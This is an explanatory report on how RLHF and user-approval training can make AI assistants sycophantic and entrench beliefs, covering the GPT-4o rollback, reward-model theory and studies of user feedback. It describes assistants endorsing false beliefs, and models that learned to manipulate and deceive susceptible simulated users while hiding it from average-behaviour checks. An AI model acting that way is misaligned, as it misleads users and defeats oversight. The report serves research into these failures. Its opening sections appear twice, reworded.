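# How AI assistants trained on user approval may entrench beliefs and values

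## The claim and the basic terms

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train these models further to give useful answers, partly by using human approval. People compare answers or click a thumbs-up, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Since people tend to like hearing that they are right, some researchers suspect that this training makes assistants agree too readily and leaves users surer of what they already thought. The worry extends to whole populations, because a popular assistant both absorbs their opinions and influences them.

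The claim is easier to examine as a chain of four links:

1. People approve of answers that agree with them.
2. Training on approval turns that preference into agreeing behaviour.
3. Agreement from an assistant strengthens what its users believe.
4. The strengthened beliefs return to developers as data for the next round of training.

Each link in the chain can be true even if the others are false. Raters might reward flattery, but a developer could give their ratings little weight. An assistant could flatter everyone without changing anyone's mind, because people may discount praise from a source that praises everything. Users could also grow more certain without affecting later models if the developer doesn't train on their conversations or ratings. Proof that chatbots flatter users therefore leaves most of the links unproven.

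### From approval to agreement

The main technique for training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score that predicts how much people would like it. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces human judges at this stage because they could never read that many answers. It also learns the judges' tastes, including ones nobody meant to teach.

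Suppose a user writes, "Summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun, right?" and the assistant replies, "Exactly! We get closer every July, which is why it's so warm." Both are wrong. The Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July, and the tilt of its axis causes the seasons. But a rater who shares the user's belief may prefer this reply to one that corrects the mistake. If enough raters make similar choices, the comparison data will link agreement with approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a reward model can learn an "agreement is good" rule from such comparisons, and how training against its scores can then amplify agreement with false premises.

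This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, a bias towards agreeing with or flattering the user regardless of the truth or merit of what they said. Usage varies. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that Lim and Lee replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two 2024 drafts of the same paper. One agreeable reply does not demonstrate a bias, because the assistant in the example might have given any user the same wrong answer to the July question. To find out, a researcher has to ask the same question with the user's opinion removed or reversed, and see whether the answer changes too.

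Developers seldom reward approval alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several signals that the company combines, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In this report, "approval-optimised assistant" means any chatbot whose training rewards answers that raters or users prefer, even where other signals favour different answers.

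## The claim and the basic terms

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train these models further to give useful answers. Part of this training relies on human approval. People compare answers or click a thumbs-up, and the training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Since people tend to like hearing that they are right, some researchers suspect that this makes assistants agree too readily and leaves users surer of what they already thought. The worry extends to whole populations, because a popular assistant both learns from their opinions and influences them.

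The claim is easier to examine as a chain of four links:

1. People approve of answers that agree with them.
2. Training on approval turns that preference into agreeing behaviour.
3. Agreement from an assistant strengthens what its users believe.
4. The strengthened beliefs return to developers as data for the next round of training.

Each link in the chain can hold even if the others fail, so proof that chatbots flatter users leaves most of the chain unproven. Raters might reward flattery, but a developer could give their ratings little weight. An assistant could flatter everyone without changing anyone's mind, because people may discount praise from a source that praises everything. Users could also grow more certain without affecting later models, if the developer doesn't train on their conversations or ratings.

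### From approval to agreement

The main technique for training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict a score for how much people would like an answer. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward model replaces human judges at this stage because they could never read that many answers. Its scores also reflect the judges' tastes, including ones that nobody meant to teach.

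Suppose a user writes, "Summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun, so we must be closest in July, right?" and the assistant replies, "Exactly! We swing in closer every July, which is why it gets so warm." Both are wrong. The Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July, and the tilt of its axis causes the seasons. But a rater who shares the user's belief may prefer this reply to one that corrects the mistake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a reward model can learn an "agreement is good" rule of thumb if enough raters make similar choices, and how training an assistant to score well on that model can then amplify its agreement with false premises.

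This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, a bias towards agreeing with or flattering the user regardless of the truth or merit of what the user said. Usage varies, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that Lim and Lee replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper in 2024. One agreeable reply does not demonstrate a bias, because the assistant in the example might have got the July question wrong for anyone. To test for bias, a researcher has to ask the same question with the user's opinion removed or reversed and see whether the answer changes with it.

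Developers seldom reward approval alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several signals that the company combines, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. An approval-optimised assistant is therefore any chatbot whose training rewards answers that raters or users prefer, even where other signals count against those answers.

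In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI thus linked user approval to sycophancy in its own widely used product, but its account does not isolate the cause. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

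Approval also does not account for all deference to users. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of fairly small open models, taken from successive stages of training. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence endorsing one of the options. Even the base models, which have learned only to predict text, moved towards the endorsed option, and they moved further when the endorsement came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When a user objected without giving a reason, base models largely kept their answer, while every version with later training dropped a correct answer more often than its base did. Some of those later versions had only learned to imitate example answers, so in these models, at least, some of the deference appeared before training used anyone's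 approval.

### Entrenchment in one person, lock-in across many

Belief entrenchment occurs when an individual becomes more confident in a view they already hold, or harder to move from it, without good new evidence. A user who becomes surer of a theorem because the assistant supplied a valid proof has learned something, unlike the user in Leeds, so the change is not entrenchment.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses "lock-in" for a state of a population in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. A persistent belief in this sense is more than popular, because it would survive good evidence against it. Nearly everyone accepts that the Earth goes round the Sun, but that consensus is harmless so long as good contrary evidence could still change it.

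Entrenchment and lock-in can each occur without the other. If a million people each became immovable in a different opinion, their beliefs would be entrenched, but there would be no lock-in. A belief could also dominate a society whose members hold it only mildly, because nobody meets a serious alternative. A narrowing range of opinion may be an early sign of lock-in, but it is weak evidence, because people may have looked at the same facts and reached the same correct answer.

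Factual beliefs and values also need separate treatment. Qiu and colleagues give geocentrism as an example of a false belief a population might converge on, and slavery and racism as examples of harmful beliefs in domains without objective truth. Measurement can in principle show that a factual belief is wrong, but it can't settle whether a moral or political value is. A critic of value lock-in must therefore either defend a moral standard or show that the population has lost the means to reconsider its values. This problem has its own philosophical literature.

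### Two loops with opposite predictions

The chain can form a loop for a single user or across all users. In the individual loop, a user states a view, the assistant supports it, and the user returns with a stronger version. If the assistant says that distance from the Sun causes the seasons, the user in Leeds might reason that Australia must also have its summer in July, and ask the assistant to confirm that. This loop doesn't require retraining, because the user brings the strengthened belief back in the next prompt. A memory feature can carry the belief from one conversation to another. OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. In the extreme form of this loop, the delusional spirals reported since 2025, a user grows dangerously confident in an outlandish belief over a long exchange.

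In the collective loop, models are trained on the views of many people, influence those views, and are then trained on the results. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a similar cycle, in which model output reflects a narrow slice of human experience, people adopt it in their own speech and thought, and the narrowing reinforces itself. The loop doesn't require flattery, since an assistant that bluntly repeated the majority opinion to everyone could produce it just as well.

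The two loops should affect a population differently. An assistant that mirrors each user should leave people as different as they were or move them further apart (polarisation), while one that learns an average of all its users and repeats it to each of them should make them more alike.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the contrast. The paper is about writing style rather than belief, but the same structure applies. Each writer *i* has a preferred style *rᵢ*, and the model has a style *q*. At every step the writer moves part of the way towards a blend of the two, where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the model's style. In the long run the writer's style settles at (1 − λ)*rᵢ* + λ*q*. If everyone uses the same model and conforms to the same degree, the *q* terms cancel, and the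 difference between two writers is (1 − λ)(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*). With λ at 0.8, a fifth of the gap between their preferences remains.

Retraining the shared model on what the authors write moves *q* to a weighted average of their own preferences. This changes where the authors gather, but they gather no more tightly than before because *q* still cancels. In this mathematical model, authors become more alike because they rely on a common source. When each author instead has a personal model that learns partly from that author's own writing, distinct styles can persist indefinitely.

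The equations cannot produce polarisation. Every step is a weighted average, so nobody can end up outside the range of styles that the writers and the language model began with. Mirroring can drive people apart only if the exchange amplifies what they bring to it, either because the assistant returns a bolder version of what it received or because the user treats an echo as independent confirmation. The averaging model leaves out both possibilities, which depend on the psychology of users and the behaviour of assistants.

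*The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025) reports a small result that fits the contrast between shared and personal systems. AI agents repeatedly chose between two pages that a user had already shown they liked. A generic agent reduced the distinctiveness of the choices, measured by how unpopular the chosen pages were, over 2.5 times as much as an agent with information about the user. Even the larger effect was only 0.13 standard deviations. The agents made the choices, so the experiment couldn't change users' opinions.

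*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalisation but concedes that it could trap users among views they already hold and erode the common knowledge that public debate requires. It weighs these risks against other researchers' finding that prolonged exposure to language models raised the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. Qiu and colleagues think personalising an assistant merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

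Existing assistants do not fit neatly on either side. They learn largely from pooled data, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that a single default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. Yet pooled training can itself produce mirroring. Users disagree about politics and religion, but if most of them like agreement, their pooled ratings will reward it, and a model that learns this will side with each of them. Such a model would probably repeat a user's stated opinion back to them, but answer an open question with something closer to the average view. According to *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), it is not yet known how far current assistants already align with the opinions of individual users.

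### Recommender systems and the origin of the idea

Both loops have a precedent in recommender systems, software that selects posts, videos or products for each user based on past behaviour. Critics have long argued that these systems create echo chambers by showing people what they already like. Recommenders can also create a collective loop, since they learn from behaviour that their earlier suggestions helped shape. In simulations, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found that this feedback made users' behaviour more alike without a corresponding benefit to them.

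Evidence from real people is mixed. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 participants in all, on a purpose-built copy of YouTube's interface. In three of them, participants chose what to watch from four suggestions. For some, three of the four took the same political side as the video they had just watched; for the rest, the split was even. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The equivalent for assistants would be a system that caters to its users, who accept what it offers, with no effect on their beliefs. However, sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers do not rule out effects from months of exposure.

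*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment with a different result. It randomly assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching it off for people who already had it had no measurable effect. The paper's explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Earlier studies on Facebook and Instagram had only switched the algorithm off, so they could have missed a lasting effect of this kind. The X result is not a clear example of an echo chamber, however, because the average shift ran in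 one political direction and neither party allegiance nor hostility between the parties changed significantly.

These findings apply only partly to chatbots. A recommender selects content made by other people, whereas an assistant writes a reply to the user's own statement and can endorse that statement outright. Recommenders also optimise for each user separately, while language models, as Qiu and colleagues observe, mostly optimise for all users at once. So even firm evidence on whether social media feeds polarise people would not settle whether assistants make people more alike.

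The other source of the idea is writing on value lock-in, the possibility that technology or institutions fix a society's values in place. Qiu and colleagues cite Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) and Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), among others. Their paper combines the two lines of thought and applies them to language models. It includes a theorem on when mutual trust between an AI and its users leads them all to a false belief, simulations, and an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations. They describe this evidence as preliminary, and the variety of users' ideas rose over time in some of the conversation data.

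## How training on human approval produces agreement

Researchers have studied the first two links of the chain, from people's approval to an assistant's agreement, for longer than the others. They noticed the agreement in 2022 and traced part of it to human ratings in 2023, but some early results seemed to contradict each other. A mathematical account from 2026 explains how training on approval can make an assistant more agreeable on some questions and less so on others.

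### The first measurements

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues, tested whether language models agree with users. The models answered multiple-choice questions in which a user first stated a view, for instance on politics or philosophy. They often chose the answer that matched the user's view, and larger models did so more often. RLHF's role was less clear. According to Yao and colleagues, who review the dispute, Perez's group found that large models already agreed with users before RLHF, and that RLHF neither added to the tendency nor removed it. But when the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran one of the tests on OpenAI's models in 2023, the base models showed little or no agreement, and only the later instruction-trained models clearly agreed with users.

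Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic requests. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer, even with the words "but I'm really not sure", cut accuracy by up to 27%. An assistant that could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" still went along with a user who credited the poem to Sylvia Plath.

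All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 described how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred, other things being equal. No feature changed that chance by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs and biases consistently had one of the strongest effects, though not always the strongest, and raters also favored truthful answers.

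Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 misconceptions, each with several possible replies. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts, and such persuasive endorsements may be rare in ordinary training. Crowdworkers without internet access mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

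Optimising answers against this reward model had mixed results. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the assistant's feedback became more biased towards users' preferences, and it repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers drew up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one with the highest score, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes and were less influenced by users' suggestions. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed to the problem.

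### How ratings become a reward

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia distinguish between training a reward model on raters' choices and then training an assistant to score well on that model. Earlier work had tended to treat these two steps together.

The first step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 0 depends only on the difference between their scores:

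P(1 preferred to 0) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₀)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 0.5 higher than the other wins 62% of the time, and one that scores 2 higher wins 88%. The difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, so it can also be calculated from the win rate. If raters prefer one answer 62% of the time, the odds are 62 to 38, and the difference in scores is the logarithm of 62/38, or about 0.49.

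When a user asserts something false, the reward model can learn whether endorsing the claim is better than correcting it only from comparisons between an answer that endorses it and one that doesn't. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure rater bias by averaging, over these mixed pairs, the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and data is unlimited, this average equals the mean reward for endorsing minus the mean reward for correcting. A positive average then means that the reward model has learned to favour agreement with the false belief.

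Agreement can win most comparisons even when the learned reward favours correction. Suppose raters choose most agreeing answers over correcting ones 60% of the time, but find one agreeing answer in twenty so grovelling that they choose it only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 57% of these comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it are −0.08, so the learned reward slightly favours correction. Real preferences also never fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. When the fit is imperfect, the theorem guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement only if the bias is large compared with the model's errors in predicting comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers.

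This bias favours the opinion of whoever is asking, whichever side they take, so a developer could balance the dataset evenly between two opposing opinions and still not remove it.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer replies that agree with the user. A supportive reply may feel kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and think the reply is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as a ChatGPT user does when clicking a thumbs-up. The crowdworkers who judged misconceptions for Sharma and colleagues were not the users who held them, so if the conjecture is right, their choices would understate the bias of real users.

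### How the reward changes the assistant

In the second step, training pushes the assistant towards answers with high rewards but penalises it for straying far from the base model, here meaning the model as it stood before this stage. A number β sets how hard training pushes. If training finds the exact optimum, the new probability of an answer *y* is

π(*y*) = π_base(*y*) × exp(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

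where *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Training of this kind makes some of the base model's possible answers more likely and others less likely, but it adds no new ones.

The main theorem follows from this formula. Let *A* be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the rate of endorsement is then

Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*

with the covariance taken over the base model's own answers. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. So training increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when the endorsing answers, among those the base model would give, tend to carry the larger weights exp(β*r*).

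When β is small, sycophancy rises if the average reward for endorsing the belief exceeds the average reward for correcting it. Shapira and colleagues call this the mean-gap condition. If the base model endorses the belief with probability *p*, the increase is roughly β × *p*(1 − *p*) × the gap between the two average rewards.

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time, which gives a reward gap of about 0.5, and the base model endorses the false belief 30% of the time. If reward depends only on whether an answer agrees with the belief or corrects it, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5β). The odds start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. At β = 1 the multiplier is 1.65 and the odds rise to 0.71, so the assistant endorses the belief about 41% of the time. At β = 4 the multiplier is 7.4 and the odds reach 3.2, so the assistant endorses the belief 76% of the time, which is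 more often than raters preferred the agreeing answer.

The same reward gap has a much smaller effect on a model that rarely endorses the belief to begin with:

| Endorsement before training | At β = 1 | At β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% |
| 10% | 15% | 45% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% |

This is why training barely affects a model that stays confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. Such a model almost always corrects the user, so training has few endorsements to promote. In the approximate formula, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.21 when the model endorses the belief 30% of the time, but only 0.01 when it does so 1% of the time. Hard optimisation weakens this protection. At β = 4, the rate in the bottom row is still low but has risen nearly sevenfold.

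In the open models that Yao and colleagues tested, confidence in this sense often did not survive the user's disagreement. When the user suggested a wrong option ("I think the answer is...") before a question that the model could answer, the versions with later training adopted it 12% to 52% of the time, but rarely on the questions where they were surest. When the user suggested it after the model had answered, those versions adopted it 61% to 100% of the time. In that case, every version of OLMo 2 with later training gave up all of its surest answers. One released model, Qwen2.5 Instruct, kept about three quarters of its surest answers, so this weakness is not inevitable.

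The worked example also assumes that every answer within a group earns the same reward. In practice rewards vary, and as β grows, the few highest-scoring answers have a greater effect on the result. Suppose every endorsement earns 1, while 99% of corrections earn 0 and the other 1% are excellent and earn 10. Endorsements have the higher average reward, so training with a small β makes them more common. But at β = 0.5 the rare excellent corrections outweigh them, and sycophancy falls. Similarly, a few exceptionally charming endorsements could increase sycophancy even if corrections had the higher average reward.

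Developers can also use a reward model without training the assistant further, by drawing *N* answers and showing the user only the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar theorem for this best-of-*N* method, in which the weight depends on an answer's rank among the base model's answers instead of on exp(β*r*). Agreement increases if endorsements are concentrated among the highest-ranked answers, and a larger *N* makes the method more likely to select one of those answers.

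Because only the ranking of the answers matters, a tiny reward gap can have the same effect as a large one. In the worked example, every endorsement outranks every correction, so the user sees a correction only if all *N* answers are corrections. With four answers, that happens 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and the user sees an endorsement the other 76%. The result would be the same if raters had preferred agreement only 51% of the time. Even a model that endorses the belief in only 1% of its answers would show the user an endorsement 47% of the time with 64 answers to choose from.

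The theorems help explain the mixed results from 2023. The covariance depends on both the reward and the base model's answers, so the same reward model can increase agreement in one assistant and reduce it in another, or do both in one assistant on different kinds of prompt.

### Tests on existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models in use favour agreement. They took questions from standard factual tests and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong guess or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 128 replies, telling it to support the user's position in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. Three public reward models, with between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

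The supportive replies earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. On most prompts, corrective replies earned the higher reward, and according to the theory, optimisation should make an assistant less sycophantic on those prompts.

To check that prediction, the researchers divided the prompts by which kind of reply the reward model favoured, then applied best-of-*N* to answers from a different model. As *N* grew, agreement with users' errors rose on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the rest. They also found that a model was more sycophantic across all the prompts after reinforcement learning from preferences than before it.

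These tests are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Replies written under an instruction to be supportive probably differ in tone as well as content, and the reward models may have been responding to the tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or warmth. Some of the prompts also fit the theory poorly. In one, the user asks the model for its favourite colour and guesses blue, which is not really a false belief.

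### How strongly raters favour agreement

The theory shows what follows if raters are biased, but measuring the strength of that bias requires data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement so far. The researchers point out that users are often right, so counting every agreeable answer as flattery would misclassify good judgment. They therefore had a language model label each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or another category, and rate how far each answer validated the claim. The model's grades matched the majority verdict of human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

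They applied it to three collections of human preferences: the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which gathered ratings in five countries to study differences in values. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of the Anthropic comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common outcome in all three. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. These rates are somewhat lower than the 62% in the worked example.

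Those totals include cases in which the user was right. On valid factual claims, where agreement does no harm, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 14.5 points in the Anthropic data and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. The collections differed sharply when the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a poor justification for treating a friend badly, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and Anthropic's crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3.

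Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators like agreement. A small average preference could still matter, because optimisation can magnify it and because the effect depends on the prompts where the user is mistaken. The researchers also note that in a dataset full of valid claims, annotators might have good reasons to reward agreement, but a model could learn from their ratings to agree whether or not a claim is valid. They did not train any models on these ratings, so they could not test whether this would happen. The gap between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that the preference for agreement depends heavily on whom a developer asks and how, though the two datasets differ in too many ways to isolate a cause.

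Evidence from successive stages of training is just as uneven. Yao and colleagues compared how often models dropped a correct answer after an objection that gave no reason. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only to imitate example answers did this most often, and later training on preferences lowered the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage, including the one that used preferences. Training on approval can evidently make models either more or less likely to abandon a correct answer, as we would expect from the covariance theorem.

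Replacing human raters does not necessarily solve the problem. Many developers now have a language model judge answers against written criteria, and those criteria can favor agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for 20 appealing values, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the criteria for social harmony, the judge was supposed to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model under each set of criteria, and again under criteria that favored the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the appealing values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values. The gap was small, but it held for all 20 values and had grown throughout training. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen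 values likely to produce it, and when they picked 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

Some agreement also arises after training. The same team tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph description of the user before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The users were synthetic, and the researchers wrote the messages to invite agreement, so the figures measure sensitivity to personal information rather than everyday behaviour.

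### Biases that raters share

Developers often check the quality of ratings by seeing whether several people agree on the same comparison. This catches careless raters but can't detect a bias that all the raters share. If three raters all believe that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun, they will all reward the assistant for confirming it, and their agreement will make the ratings look especially reliable.

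In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply this reasoning to raters' working conditions. Rating is often contract labour, and some of it involves prompts about abuse, violence or self-harm. They suggest that people who do such work under strain for long periods may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If raters share a vendor, schedule and material, their preferences might all shift in the same direction.

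They calculate how a modest shift could pass through RLHF. Suppose 20% of ratings come from people in this state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply. The overall preference for that reply then rises from 50% to 53%, which is a reward gap of 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry model. At β = 4, this gap multiplies the odds of the validating reply by about 1.6. Collecting more ratings would not help, because the errors all favor the validating reply and so don't average out.

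Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

These numbers are all illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a shift among people who rate chatbot answers. They predict that a rater's taste for validating replies grows with exposure to distressing material, but only a company with records of individual raters could check this. Their hypothesis also concerns emotional validation rather than agreement with beliefs. But the general argument about agreement checks doesn't depend on their hypothesis, and it applies to any misconception or preference that raters share.

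### Training on users' own reactions

Developers can also train models on the reactions of users, who, unlike paid raters, don't work to instructions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to win approval. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily have missed the problem. The experiment shows that such training can teach a model to manipulate and deceive, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often real users would reward that behaviour.

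About five months later, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which added a reward for thumbs-up clicks, provided an example from a widely used product. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. In its first statement, on 29 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as describing the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

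The update had passed several kinds of test. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that automated evaluations before release did not reveal the problem. Human testers were told to look at tone and style but were given no explicit instructions about sycophancy. OpenAI's staff also try out new models before launch in what the company calls "vibe checks", which it describes as a way to catch problems that automated tests miss (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". But a small number of users who were given the update for comparison with the old version responded positively, so OpenAI released it.

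That last test was very unlikely to expose the fault. OpenAI explains that the test relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Clicks of the same kind had helped train the model, so a version that had learned to please users would naturally do well. These measures also show only whether people like an assistant, not whether it has made them more confident in something false. The other research on this link has the same limit because reward models scored text, Williams's users were simulations, and the 2023 study asked crowdworkers to choose between answers but didn't check whether their own beliefs had changed. There is therefore good evidence that training on approval can produce agreeable assistants, but it doesn't establish that those assistants change what their users believe.

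OpenAI learned of the fault after release, when people complained about the flattery. Restoring the earlier version took about 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. The company kept user feedback as a training signal, but said it would change how it collected feedback and give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

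## How an agreeing chatbot can raise a rational user's confidence in a falsehood

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to examine whether an assistant that agrees with everyone can mislead even careful users, who might be expected to give its agreement little weight. Their simulated user draws the right conclusion from every reply, given what she assumes about the chatbot, yet she can still become almost certain of something false. Reports of delusional spirals since 2025 prompted the work, but the model contains no data from real users. It offers a possible mechanism for the third link in the chain, from agreement to stronger belief.

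### One round of conversation

The user wants to settle a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulations the true answer is "safe", and she starts out undecided, giving each answer a probability of 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in line with her current belief. If she thinks it 70% likely that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so and a 30% chance that she says they are safe.
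2. The bot privately draws two relevant facts from the world. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The bot reports one fact to the user, or something it presents as a fact.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability to new evidence.

The bot's reply in step 3 is either impartial or sycophantic. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever will most confirm the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the report is false. Suppose the user says that vaccines worry her, and the two facts are that a study found no link between vaccines and autism and that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. An impartial bot is equally likely to mention either. A sycophantic bot mentions the allergic reaction or falsely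 claims that the study found a link. The bot has no fixed position on vaccines, so if she calls them safe in the next round, it will support that instead.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the chance that any given reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user reaches 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. The 99% threshold stands for the point at which someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

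### Why twelve confirmations are enough

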